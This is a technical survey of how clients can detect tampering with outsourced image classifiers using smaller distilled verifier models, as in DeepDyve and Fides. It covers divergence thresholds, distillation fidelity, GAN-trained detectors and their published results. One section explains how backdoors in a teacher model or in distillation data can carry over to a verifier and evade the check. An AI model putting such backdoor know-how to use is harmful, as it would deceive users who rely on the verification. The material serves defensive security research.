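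In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) used the Jensen-Shannon divergence in a similar way. They trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, on ordinary pictures only. The autoencoder reproduces ordinary pictures closely but tends to change adversarial ones. MagNet runs the classifier on both the original picture and its reconstruction, and treats a large divergence between the two posteriors as a sign of attack.

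They had a problem with very confident classifiers. When one raw score is far above the rest, softmax gives that class a probability close to 1 for both the original and the reconstruction. The divergence is then tiny even if the other scores have changed a lot. To fix this, they divided every raw score by a *temperature* T greater than 1 before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores in the first road-sign example give about 0.68, 0.20 and 0.12 instead of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, so changes in the lower scores have more effect on the divergence.

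A client that receives only the posterior can make exactly the same adjustment by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one, provided the service hasn't rounded small values to zero.

*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports that another type of adversarial example usually got past MagNet, even when the attacker was unaware of the defence.

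Feature squeezing and MagNet run one model on two versions of a picture. Fides runs two models on the same picture, so it can also respond to changes in the service model's weights or in the posterior itself. However, the two models can disagree even when nothing is wrong.

### When an attack brings the models closer

Kumar and colleagues measured how prediction switching affects the divergence between a service model and its verifier. They separated the pictures the two models had agreed on before the attack from those they had disagreed on. The table gives the average Jeffreys divergence for a ResNet-152 service model and a ResNet-50 verifier.

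| Images | Agreed: before attack | Agreed: after attack | Disagreed: before attack | Disagreed: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 13.09 | 4.76 | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 9.53 | 4.77 | 3.67 |
| ImageNet | 0.035 | 3.96 | 1.30 | 1.07 |

Where the models had agreed, the attack greatly increased the divergence. This is expected, because to change the label, the operator must take probability away from the class both models favoured. The increase is largest when both models are very certain. In the two-class formula above, a divergence of 13.09 corresponds to a δ of about two in a million, and 3.96 to a δ of about 1.6%. The smaller increase on ImageNet probably means the models were less certain there.

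For inputs on which the models had disagreed, the attack lowered the average divergence. In the road-sign example, suppose the service model misclassifies the sign without any tampering and outputs (0.07, 0.90, 0.03), while the verifier still gives (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). The Jeffreys divergence is 1.57. If the operator swaps the top two values, the client receives (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), which corrects the label and lowers the divergence to 0.04.

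The client sees the same two posteriors whether the service model made an honest mistake or the operator replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. No formula based on them can separate the two cases with certainty, so a detector can only estimate which is more likely.

The drop was much smaller on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A swap makes the models agree only if the new label is the one the verifier chose. With 100 or 1,000 classes, the service model's second choice probably matches the verifier's first choice less often.

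The averages fell for all nine combinations of dataset and network that Kumar and colleagues tested. Their figures only partly support their claim that an attack on these pictures also narrows the spread of the divergence. The standard deviation of the Jeffreys divergence fell for all three networks on CIFAR-10 but rose in five of the other six combinations.

A single threshold therefore works badly. On CIFAR-10, an alarm for any value above 8 would probably catch most swaps on pictures where the models had agreed, and few honest disagreements would trigger it. But it would miss nearly all swaps on pictures where the models had disagreed, as well as a near-tie like the one in the road-sign example. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch more swaps, but almost every honest disagreement would raise a false alarm.

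The right threshold also changes with the dataset. On ImageNet, attacks on inputs where the models had agreed produced a lower average divergence than disagreements without an attack did on CIFAR-10. A threshold of 8 would therefore miss nearly every attack on ImageNet.

More than one cut-off point on the Jeffreys divergence might help, because the CIFAR-10 averages alternate between honest and attacked predictions as the divergence rises: 0.009 for honest agreement, 1.75 for attacks on pictures where the models had disagreed, 4.76 for honest disagreement and 13.09 for attacks on pictures where they had agreed. A rule could therefore treat some middle values as more suspicious than higher ones. This may be why cross-entropy alone was enough for one version of Fides's detector. On ImageNet, however, the averages for honest disagreement and for attacks on pictures where the models had disagreed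 are only 0.23 apart, and both have standard deviations of nearly 0.6, so cut-off points could hardly separate the two groups.

### When the service returns less than a full posterior

If a service returns only a label, not the full posterior that Fides needs, the client can still look up the probability the verifier gives that label. In the road-sign example, the verifier gives 0.80 to "stop" and 0.15 to "yield". A probability of 0.15 may indicate a problem, but the client would see the same figure for a crude swap, a near-tie or an ordinary mistake by the service model.

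Some of the divergences also can no longer distinguish honest answers from altered ones. If the client treats the label as a posterior with a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the others, total variation is 0.20 for the honest answer and 0.85 for either altered one. The Jeffreys divergence is infinite for all three, because the verifier gives some probability to classes whose probability is now 0.

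Comparing labels is an especially weak way to detect that an operator has substituted a cheaper model. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, cite a compression method that shrank an image classifier's storage 49-fold and reduced its accuracy by only 0.33%. On ordinary pictures, the labels from such a model would almost always look normal. He and colleagues sent the service a few specially altered pictures, chosen so that even a small change in the weights would visibly change the output. They detected more than 99% of altered models with fewer than ten such pictures. Preparing the pictures requires access to the original model. The method tests the stored model, so it wouldn't reveal that the operator had edited the answer to one customer's request.

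A service might instead return the top few classes with their probabilities. The client can then combine the remaining classes into one called "other", do the same with the verifier's posterior, and compare the shorter lists. Nielsen describes *information monotonicity*, the property that merging classes never increases the KL, Jeffreys or Jensen-Shannon divergence. The same is true of total variation. The divergence between the shorter lists is therefore a lower bound on the divergence between the full posteriors.

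Comparing only the top label and score sometimes loses little information. If the server returns "yield, 0.90" after a swap, the client compares (0.90, 0.10) with the verifier's (0.15, 0.85). Total variation is still 0.75, and the Jeffreys divergence falls only from 1.57 to 1.47. In other cases, the whole difference disappears. For example, posteriors of (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) and (0.50, 0.02, 0.48) have a total variation of 0.46, but both become (0.50, 0.50) when the client knows only the top score. A driver might not care, because the label is the same in both, but the lost difference could have been a sign of an altered input or a substituted model.

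If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, every value below 0.005 becomes zero, and the KL and Jeffreys divergences can become infinite even for an honest answer. Replacing the zeros with a small positive number avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. With 1,000 classes, the values rounded to zero may add up to a substantial share of the posterior.

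## How small can the verifier be and still agree?

A smaller verifier model takes less computation per input, but it disagrees with the service model more often even when nobody has tampered with the answer. Each of these disagreements triggers another run of the service model in DeepDyve and may cause the detector in Fides to raise a false alarm.

The smallest verifier therefore doesn't always add the least computation. In an invented example from Li and colleagues, the service model is almost never wrong. A verifier 1% of its size is right 80% of the time, so the service model must rerun on about 20% of inputs, and the check adds 21% to the computation. A verifier 5% of its size is right 92% of the time, and the check adds only 13%. At 10% of the size, accuracy rises to 94%, but the check adds 16%, because the larger verifier uses more extra computation than it saves in reruns.

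### DeepDyve's cost formula

Li and colleagues produce candidate verifiers by making a network narrower. A *width multiplier*, α, sets the share of channels (the parallel feature maps a layer computes) that each layer keeps. If α is 0.1, a layer with 100 channels keeps ten. A layer's computation is proportional to its number of input channels times its number of output channels. Both are multiplied by α, so the verifier needs about α² times the computation of the service model. This estimate is slightly low because the three colour inputs and the number of classes stay the same.

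Let f(α) be the *consistency*, the share of inputs on which the two labels match when there is no fault. Faults are rare enough to ignore in the average cost. The extra computation, as a share of one run of the service model, is then

O(α) = α² + 1 − f(α)

Li and colleagues measured the consistency of verifiers of several sizes and fitted a simple curve to the results:

f(α) = b − a/α

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the dataset. Substituting the curve into the cost gives

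O(α) = α² + a/α + 1 − b

The slope of this function is 2α − a/α². When α is very small, the slope is negative, because widening the verifier saves more in reruns than it adds in computation. When α is large, the opposite is true. The slope is zero where α³ = a/2, so the cheapest verifier has

α = ∛(a/2)

At this point a/α equals 2α², and the lowest possible cost is 3α² + 1 − b.

For CIFAR-10, the fitted constants are a = 0.003 and b = 0.94. The best α is the cube root of 0.0015, or about 0.11. The table shows what the formula predicts for this and other widths.

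| α | Verifier | Reruns | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| 0.08 | 0.6% | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.11 | 1.2% | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| 0.20 | 4.0% | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.50 | 25.0% | 6.6% | 31.6% |

Reruns make up nearly nine-tenths of the overhead at the best width. Six of the 9.9 percentage points come from the term 1 − b, which changing the width cannot reduce. The exact width matters little, since any α between 0.08 and 0.16 keeps the overhead within about half a percentage point of the minimum.

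The measured overhead for CIFAR-10 was 9.18%, close to the prediction. For the traffic signs, the published constants, a = 0.007 and b = 1.0, give a best α of 0.15 and an overhead of 6.9%, but the measured overhead was only 2.68%. One of the constants is probably misprinted or too heavily rounded. The fitted curve also can't be right at full width. It gives a consistency of 93.7% for CIFAR-10, but an exact copy of the service model would agree with the original every time. The theorem finds the minimum of this fitted curve, so a provider still has to measure real verifiers.

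### Harder datasets and merged classes

The next table shows the measured results for all four datasets. The verifier's own cost is the total overhead minus the reruns.

| Images | Classes | Service model's accuracy | Labels match | Verifier | Reruns | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99.40% | 98.75% | 1.43% | 1.25% | 2.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.15% | 91.62% | 0.80% | 8.38% | 9.18% |
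| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 85.20% | 79.19% | 16.10% | 20.81% | 36.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 80.11% | 75.82% | 3.30% | 24.18% | 27.48% |

Agreement varies with the accuracy of the service model, not the number of classes. The two models agree most often on traffic signs, which have more than four times as many classes as CIFAR-10 but are easier to classify. Tiny-ImageNet requires the most total computation because its verifier takes a lot of computation to run. Li and colleagues tried only five verifier sizes on that dataset because training took so long, so a verifier that needs less computation may exist.

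Merging easily confused classes reduces the number of reruns on hard datasets. Li and colleagues' procedure for choosing which classes to merge needs two tables. One estimates, from simulated faults, how often a fault turns each class into each other class, and multiplies that by the harm the confusion would do. The other records how often the two models honestly disagree about each pair of classes. The procedure then works as follows:

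1. Put every class in its own group.
2. Find the pairs of groups whose merger would lose the least fault coverage. Many pairs tie, because faults rarely or never confuse them.
3. Among the tied pairs, merge the one that would save the most reruns.
4. Add up the merged groups' entries in both tables and repeat until two groups remain.

Each merger gives one candidate set of classes. Li and colleagues tested the candidates with more simulated faults and chose the one with the best balance of coverage and overhead.

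Merging barely reduces total overhead when every mistake counts equally, with a drop of at most 0.12 percentage points on any dataset. The reduction is larger when some mistakes matter less. Li and colleagues gave the quarter of classes with the lowest precision a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 100. Overhead then fell from 9.18% to 6.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.48% to 24.02% on CIFAR-100, while weighted coverage fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

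The overhead of about 10% on CIFAR-100 depends even more on the weights. Ignoring mismatches in the three-quarters of classes with the lowest precision cut the overhead from 27.48% to 16.17%, which was about two-thirds of the total saving. Merging then reduced it to 9.88%.

### Teaching the verifier to imitate

DeepDyve and Fides both train the verifier by *knowledge distillation*, in which a small *student* model learns to imitate a larger *teacher*, here the service model. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave the method its usual form in 2015.

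In ordinary training, a road sign's label gives the model only the correct answer, "stop". The service model's posterior of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) also shows that this sign looks more like "yield" than "speed limit". Raising the temperature, as MagNet does, gives such differences more weight.

DeepDyve trains its verifier to minimise a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

L = λT² · H(p⁽ᵀ⁾, q⁽ᵀ⁾) + (1 − λ) · H(y, q)

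Here p⁽ᵀ⁾ and q⁽ᵀ⁾ are the posteriors of the service model and the verifier at temperature T, q is the verifier's ordinary posterior, and y gives the true class a probability of 1. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The factor T² compensates for the weaker training signal from the first term at higher temperatures.

The first term trains the verifier to agree with the service model, and the second trains it to be right. These goals conflict when the service model is wrong. Li and colleagues want the verifier to copy the wrong label in those cases, because a correct label would cause a pointless rerun.

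Kumar and colleagues use a variant they call greedy distillation transfer learning. It starts with a small model that somebody has already trained on public data. The early layers of an image classifier mostly detect general features such as edges, so the provider may not need to retrain them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze every layer except the last, and train the last by distillation on the provider's own pictures.
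2. Compare the verifier's accuracy with that of the service model.
3. Stop if the verifier has reached a set fraction of the service model's accuracy. Otherwise unfreeze the layer before and train again.
4. After training, *quantize* the verifier by converting its weights from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers. This cuts their storage to about a quarter without further training.

A fraction closer to 1 gives a more accurate verifier but takes more training. The published pseudocode puts the fraction on the wrong side of the comparison, so anyone who copied it would usually train every layer. In the developers' own tests, the greedy method was more accurate than distilling a model from scratch or ordinary fine-tuning. Each pass through the data took about as long as in fine-tuning.

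Kumar and colleagues also change the balance between the two goals during training. They give the service model's posterior a large weight at first and a smaller one later, so that the verifier can do better on pictures the service model gets wrong. This helps with re-classification, but it also creates disagreements that don't come from tampering, which the detector has to tolerate. DeepDyve's developers preferred the opposite, and their choice seems better for detecting tampering alone.

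### How small are the verifiers in Fides?

Kumar and colleagues tested three pairs of models from the same families. The last three columns give the service model's accuracy, then the verifier's.

| Service model | Verifier | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 60.4M, 25.6M | 93.8%, 93.4% | 77.0%, 77.3% | 73.0%, 70.7% |
| DenseNet-201 | DenseNet-121 | 20.2M, 8.1M | 94.9%, 95.3% | 78.7%, 76.1% | 73.3%, 69.7% |
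| EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNet-B0 | 66.7M, 5.3M | 96.7%, 96.9% | 83.8%, 83.4% | 79.7%, 72.2% |

Two of the three verifiers have about 40% as many parameters as the model they check, which is a modest reduction. In DeepDyve, the CIFAR-10 verifier needed less than 1% of the computation of a ResNet-152. Quantization saves memory. ResNet-50's weights take up about 26 megabytes at 8 bits each, compared with 242 megabytes for ResNet-152 at 32 bits. Quantization improves speed less, because the quantized verifier still calculates in floating point. The DenseNet verifier took slightly longer inside the enclave than its service model took outside.

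The EfficientNet verifier has a twelfth as many parameters as its service model. It matches the service model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but is 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet. A provider with a hard task may therefore have to choose between a verifier that is not very small and one that is clearly less accurate.

### Equal accuracy does not mean equal outputs

In three of the nine combinations, the verifier is more accurate than the service model, but the two can still disagree because they can be wrong on different pictures. If the service model is right on a share s of inputs and the verifier on a share v, their labels match on at least s + v − 1 of the inputs and at most 1 − |s − v|. For the ResNet pair on CIFAR-10, honest disagreement could therefore be between 0.4% and 12.9%. On ImageNet, it could be between 2.4% and 56.3%. Kumar and colleagues give the accuracies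 but not the share of matching labels, and their rule for stopping training also uses only accuracy.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student model's accuracy from its *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces its teacher's outputs. They trained students on the teacher's predicted probabilities, without true labels. They often gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle match the teacher perfectly.

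On an easy task, the student network copied its teacher almost completely. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, and the two agreed on more than 99% of test pictures once the student had seen enough examples. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-56 as both teacher and student, it stayed below 80% even with 50,000 artificial pictures added to the training data. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training method reached 86% agreement.

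Two reasonably accurate models agree on many pictures because both are right, so some of this agreement did not come from imitation. As a control, the researchers distilled students from a second teacher, which they had trained independently. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

Stanton and colleagues found that larger students did little better, and that the problem also appeared with another architecture, on ImageNet and in classifying film reviews. The main difficulty was in the training. A ResNet-20 student matched a teacher with the same architecture on only 79% of its own training pictures after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. It reached almost 100% only when its starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random numbers. A mixture with 25% teacher weights was not enough.

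A verifier can't use this shortcut, because it is smaller than the service model and the weights don't correspond. Larger students hardly helped, which is consistent with DeepDyve's CIFAR-10 formula, where six percentage points of disagreement don't depend on width. However, Li and colleagues report nearly 100% consistency on the training pictures for all four datasets, so their verifiers disagreed with the service model mostly on new pictures. The result for traffic signs shows that the low figures from CIFAR-100 don't apply to every task.

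### Fidelity studies from 2025 and 2026

Later work mostly supports the finding that students are imperfect copies. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text. They compared each distilled student with two controls, one trained without a teacher and one trained with a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability and so had no knowledge to pass on. Distilled students often resembled the teacher only slightly more than the controls did, and the largest gains in accuracy often came from the fake teacher.

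Where distillation made a student more like its teacher, agreement rose most on pictures the teacher got wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety risk, because harmful errors may pass from teacher to student. For a tampering check it is partly an advantage, because a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the untampered service model causes fewer false alarms.

Findings on temperature conflict, so a provider would have to test several values. Stanton and colleagues got better agreement on CIFAR-100 at a temperature of 4 than at 1, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that higher temperatures significantly reduced the resemblance.

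Studies also disagree about whether fidelity, a student's agreement with its teacher, matters for accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students less data than their teachers had. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the data, distilled students were about 25 percentage points more accurate than students trained on labels. Fidelity never reached 100%, but the students that gained most in accuracy also tended to gain most in fidelity. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, by contrast, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied language models and found a significant correlation between accuracy and fidelity in only two of 14 sets of questions, and it was negative in both. Accuracy is therefore an unreliable substitute for measuring agreement.

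Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that students distilled separately from the same teacher can differ substantially. Their experiments covered linear regression, small neural networks and language models, but not image classifiers. If the same is true of verifiers, a provider that retrains its verifier would have to retest its detector, because the new verifier may disagree with the service model on different inputs than the old one did.

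The most encouraging results come from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled models that identify which sprays of particles came from a top quark. They paired six teachers with five students, most of them about a tenth of the teacher's size. The students copied their teachers closely, including mistakes that only their own teacher made. A student with 2,000 parameters was as accurate as a standard model with 2.1 million, though this again measures accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher. The task has only two classes and 1.2 million training examples, which probably makes imitation much easier than on CIFAR-100.

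*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student's benchmark score should not be the default evidence that distillation has worked. For a verifier, it would be more useful to report how often its labels match the service model's and the spread of the divergence between their outputs on new inputs, with separate results for inputs the service model gets wrong.

### When the teacher or the pretrained model has a backdoor

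Copying the service model's mistakes is dangerous if an attacker planted them. Fides can detect a backdoor that a server operator adds after the provider has trained the verifier, because the verifier doesn't have it. But if the service model already had the backdoor during distillation, the verifier might learn it too. Both models would then classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign, for example, and the client wouldn't detect the backdoor because the predictions agree.

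Whether the backdoor carries over depends on the trigger. According to *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), distillation on clean pictures removes a backdoor with an artificial trigger, because the student never sees the trigger, but the backdoor can survive if the trigger occurs naturally in those pictures. *BackWeak* (2025) describes faint triggers that have little effect on clean models but give an attacker almost complete control of a backdoored teacher. The backdoor reliably passed to students with other architectures and under three types of distillation. Clean training pictures therefore offer some protection, but a provider can't rely on them against an attacker who designs the trigger to survive.

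The problem can also come from the distillation data. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, left the teacher clean and added pictures that contained a trigger and that the teacher already misclassified as the attacker's chosen class. The student learned to connect the trigger with that class, while its accuracy on clean pictures stayed competitive. A verifier trained this way would support a false answer whenever the client's picture contained the trigger and the operator returned the attacker's chosen class.

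The public model from which the verifier starts is another weak point in Fides. Kumar and colleagues assume that its weights are trustworthy and leave attacks on them out of scope. The greedy method stops as soon as the verifier is accurate enough, so it may never retrain the early layers. A backdoor in those layers would then remain, and attestation would not reveal it.

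## How is tampering told apart from honest disagreement?

Kumar and colleagues first compare both models' labels with the correct labels to separate tampering from ordinary mistakes. This gives the same five cases that Fides uses for re-classification.

### The five cases

The table shows the cases for a picture of a stop sign. The last column assumes that tampering changes the service model's label.

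| Case | Service model | Verifier | Labels before tampering | Labels after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | stop | stop | same | different |
| Only the service model right | stop | yield | different | same if the operator picks "yield" |
| Only the verifier right | yield | stop | different | same if the edit happens to restore "stop" |
| Both wrong, differently | yield | speed limit | different | same if the operator picks "speed limit" |
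| Both wrong, alike | yield | yield | same | different |

The divergences in the earlier section suggest that tampering is easiest to notice when both models were right. If only the service model was right, the operator can replace its answer with the verifier's wrong one, so the two labels match. The operator has little to gain from tampering when the service model was already wrong.

Kumar and colleagues don't report how often each case occurs, but the models' accuracies put bounds on it. On ImageNet, the EfficientNet verifier is less accurate than the cloud model by enough that it must contradict a correct answer on at least 7.6% of pictures. The two EfficientNet models are both right on at least 93.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and the two ResNet models are both right on at most 71% of ImageNet pictures.

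Honest disagreement tends to occur on hard pictures. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) compared four image classifiers with quantized copies of themselves. The similarity between the two outputs fell below 0.8 for 5% to 18% of predictions. Accuracy was 26% to 45% on those predictions and 70% to 74% on the rest. If the same holds for Fides, many of its false alarms will fall on answers that were wrong anyway. That makes false alarms less of a problem for a client who only wants correct answers, but it doesn't help a client who wants to know whether the operator is honest.

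When both models make the same mistake, the client gets no warning. That is correct as far as tampering goes, since there was none, but the answer is still wrong. Separately built models share mistakes more often than one might expect. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers tend to make similar judgments even when they have different underlying networks or learned from different sets of labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of questions and 60% on another, at least about twice the baseline rates. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A verifier distilled from the service model probably shares more errors with it than a separately built model would.

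### Why Fides learns its rule

The earlier paper *Less is More* (2018) compares a classifier with a second one trained on a cleaned-up version of the same data, and rejects a picture if the KL divergence between their outputs exceeds a fixed threshold. With a suitable threshold, the method detected nearly all adversarial examples while rejecting an acceptable share of normal pictures. It had trouble with very small changes to the picture, so the researchers added further checks.

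The detector in Fides is a neural network, because a fixed threshold would work badly for the reasons given earlier. A network could learn a more complicated rule, but if it learned only from known attacks, it might miss attacks unlike them. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the detector against a second network that keeps producing new false posteriors.

The method comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). In the original version, a *generator* turns random numbers into artificial data, such as pictures, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a sample is real. Each network trains against the other. In theory, if both are flexible enough, the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the real data, and the discriminator can no longer tell real samples from generated ones.

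### Training the generator and the detector

The generator in Fides produces posteriors. It consists of a copy of the trained service model with four extra layers, and it takes a picture from the provider's private data as input. In outline, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The service model and the verifier classify a picture, giving the honest posteriors p and q.
2. The generator produces a false posterior, g, for the same picture.
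3. The detector, D, receives the honest pair (p, q) and the forged pair (g, q). For each it outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "no attack".
4. The detector's weights change to separate the two pairs better, and the generator's weights change to make the next forgery harder to detect.

The objective for both networks is

min over G, max over D: E[ln D(p, q)] + E[ln(1 − D(g, q))] − E[ln(1 − g_y)]

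Here E is the average over pictures, and g_y is the probability the generator assigns to the true class. The first term rises when the detector accepts honest answers, and the second rises when it rejects forgeries, so training the detector maximizes both. Training the generator minimizes the whole expression, which the generator can do by producing posteriors the detector accepts and by giving the true class little probability.

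The original method has no third term. Without it, the generator could learn to reproduce the service model's honest answer, which no detector could reject. Kumar and colleagues write the whole posterior in this term and describe it as the cross-entropy with the true label, which can't be right, because minimising an ordinary cross-entropy would train the generator to give correct answers. The formula matches their stated aim if the posterior is read as the probability of the true class.

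In practice the generator minimises a loss of its own:

L = −ln D(g, q) − ln(1 − g_y)

The table shows this loss for three possible posteriors for the stop sign. Each posterior lists the probabilities of "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", in that order. The detector's outputs are invented.

| Generator's posterior | Detector's output | Loss from detection | Loss from the true class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
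| (0.07, 0.90, 0.03) | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 3.07 |
| (0.40, 0.57, 0.03) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.43 |
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.35 |

The crude swap has the highest loss because the detector easily rejects it. The honest-looking posterior gets past the detector but gives the right answer. The posterior that is wrong by a modest margin has the lowest loss, and it is the kind of forgery Kumar and colleagues want because its wrong answer resembles a natural mistake.

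The loss penalizes correct labels but doesn't rule them out. A posterior of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) still has the label "stop", and its loss from the true class is only 0.51. Some forgeries may therefore keep the correct label, and the detector would learn to treat them as attacks.

The generator isn't guaranteed to find every important kind of attack. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to these networks, explains that the proofs of convergence assume training can adjust the two functions directly. Real training adjusts the weights of deep networks, so the proofs don't apply. Fides also leaves out the random numbers that let a standard generator produce many forgeries for a given picture, so its generator can produce only one at each stage of training. Kumar and colleagues argue that their approach searches the possible attacks more thoroughly, but they don't compare it with a detector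 trained on a fixed list of attacks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The detector may also mistake too many honest disagreements for attacks because of the pictures used to train it. The generator draws on the private data that the provider used to train the service model and the verifier. DeepDyve's models agreed on nearly all of their training pictures and disagreed mostly on new ones. If the same is true in Fides, the detector gets few examples of honest disagreement during training. Training it on pictures that neither model had seen would avoid this, but Kumar and colleagues don't mention setting any aside.

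### Whole posteriors or a single number

Kumar and colleagues built one version of the detector that takes both posteriors as input (2,000 numbers for ImageNet) and another that takes only the cross-entropy between them. Both are small networks with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. With the full posteriors as input, checking an ImageNet answer takes about 13 times as long as checking a CIFAR-10 answer, though even the slowest check took less than 260 microseconds on the client devices they tested.

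Two predictions can have nearly the same cross-entropy even when their posteriors are obviously different. Suppose the verifier gives the stop sign (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). An honest but unsure service model might return (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), with a cross-entropy of 1.11. The near-tie from the earlier example, (0.485, 0.485, 0.03), has a cross-entropy of 1.12. A detector that takes only the cross-entropy must treat these almost identically, whereas a detector that takes the posteriors could learn that an almost exact tie between two classes is unusual.

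Even so, the two versions had similar accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found this in preliminary tests but give no separate figures, so it isn't clear how close the versions were or on which attacks. The finding suggests that the rest of the posterior added little, or that the training didn't make good use of it. A few cut-off points might therefore be enough, and a provider could find them by plotting the cross-entropy for honest and attacked answers, without training a generator.

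### Detection results

To test the detector, Kumar and colleagues picked an average of about 9,000 pictures at random from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used the ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet pairs and four groups of attacks:

- direct edits that change the label without trying to hide;
- plausible edits, such as the near-tie, or a false posterior that the attacker adjusts with the help of a home-made verifier;
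- adversarial inputs from the fast gradient sign method and from projected gradient descent, which repeats a similar step several times;
- backdoors in the service model.

The test also included the service model's untampered answers for the same pictures. The table gives the share of all cases, attacked and untampered, that the detector classified correctly. Each cell lists results for the ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet pairs, in that order.

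| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edits | 95.1%, 96.6%, 97.9% | 91.6%, 90.2%, 92.4% | 79.4%, 77.8%, 77.8% |
| Plausible edits | 95.3%, 96.8%, 98.3% | 86.6%, 82.9%, 88.2% | 78.3%, 77.5%, 74.9% |
| Adversarial inputs | 89.1%, 95.5%, 96.1% | 94.5%, 95.6%, 95.2% | 80.4%, 78.7%, 79.5% |
| Backdoors | 87.9%, 88.7%, 82.2% | 91.9%, 93.5%, 86.1% | 80.6%, 82.4%, 85.3% |

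Plausible edits were no harder to detect than direct ones on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 they lowered detection accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points. The CIFAR-10 result is probably because both models are extremely confident on that dataset. If the verifier gives the wrong class a probability of one in a million, a full swap raises the cross-entropy to about 13.8. A near-tie raises it to about half that, which is still far above the usual value for honest agreement.

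ImageNet is the hardest of the three datasets, and detection accuracy there was between 75% and 85%. Random guessing would score 50% if half the cases were attacks. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a more accurate service model leads to better detection. This is broadly true across datasets but not within ImageNet, where EfficientNet has the most accurate service model and the lowest detection score on plausible edits. EfficientNet also has the largest accuracy gap between service model and verifier, which may matter more than the service model's accuracy.

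The backdoor results don't follow the same pattern. The EfficientNet pair on CIFAR-10 had the best score of all on edited posteriors but only 82.2% on backdoors. Kumar and colleagues don't explain this, or say whether they removed pictures on which the trigger or adversarial change failed to alter the label. If they didn't, the test would count a verdict of "no attack" on those pictures as an error, even though the client had received the right answer.

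The summary figures are higher than the table supports. Kumar and colleagues report an average accuracy of 91.15%, but the plain average of the 36 figures is 87.8%. They also describe accuracy on ImageNet as "still higher than 87%", but the highest ImageNet figure in the table is 85.3% and the ImageNet average is 79.4%.

Another version of the paper also gives different figures for the ResNet pair on ImageNet, with 85.8% on direct edits and 86.6% on plausible ones, rather than 79.4% and 78.3%. Each figure is based on roughly 18,000 cases, so the random choice of pictures would account for less than one percentage point of the difference. The researchers presumably changed the detector or the test.

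All of these tests used image classifiers on ordinary photographs, so it is unclear how well the same training would work for speech, text or medical scans.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A detector with 90% accuracy might miss a fifth of attacks and raise no false alarms, or it might catch every attack and reject a fifth of good answers. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that a single figure such as accuracy is usually not enough for a detection system, because it hides this difference. The difference matters even more when attacks are rare. Kumar and colleagues don't report detection and false alarm rates separately.

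They do, however, report a second measure, the *F1-score*, from which the missing rates can be estimated. An F1-score describes how well a detector recognises one class. It is twice the number of cases correctly assigned to that class, divided by the same number plus all the errors. Suppose half the cases are attacks and the class is "no attack". Let A be the accuracy, F the F1-score and r the share of untampered answers that the detector accepts. Then

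F = r / (r + 1 − A), so r = F(1 − A) / (1 − F)

For direct edits on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet pair, A is 0.9157 and F is 0.9176, so r is 0.939 and the false alarm rate is 6.1%. The error rates on the two halves of the test add up to 16.9%, twice the overall error rate of 8.43%. The remaining 10.7% is the share of attacks the detector missed.

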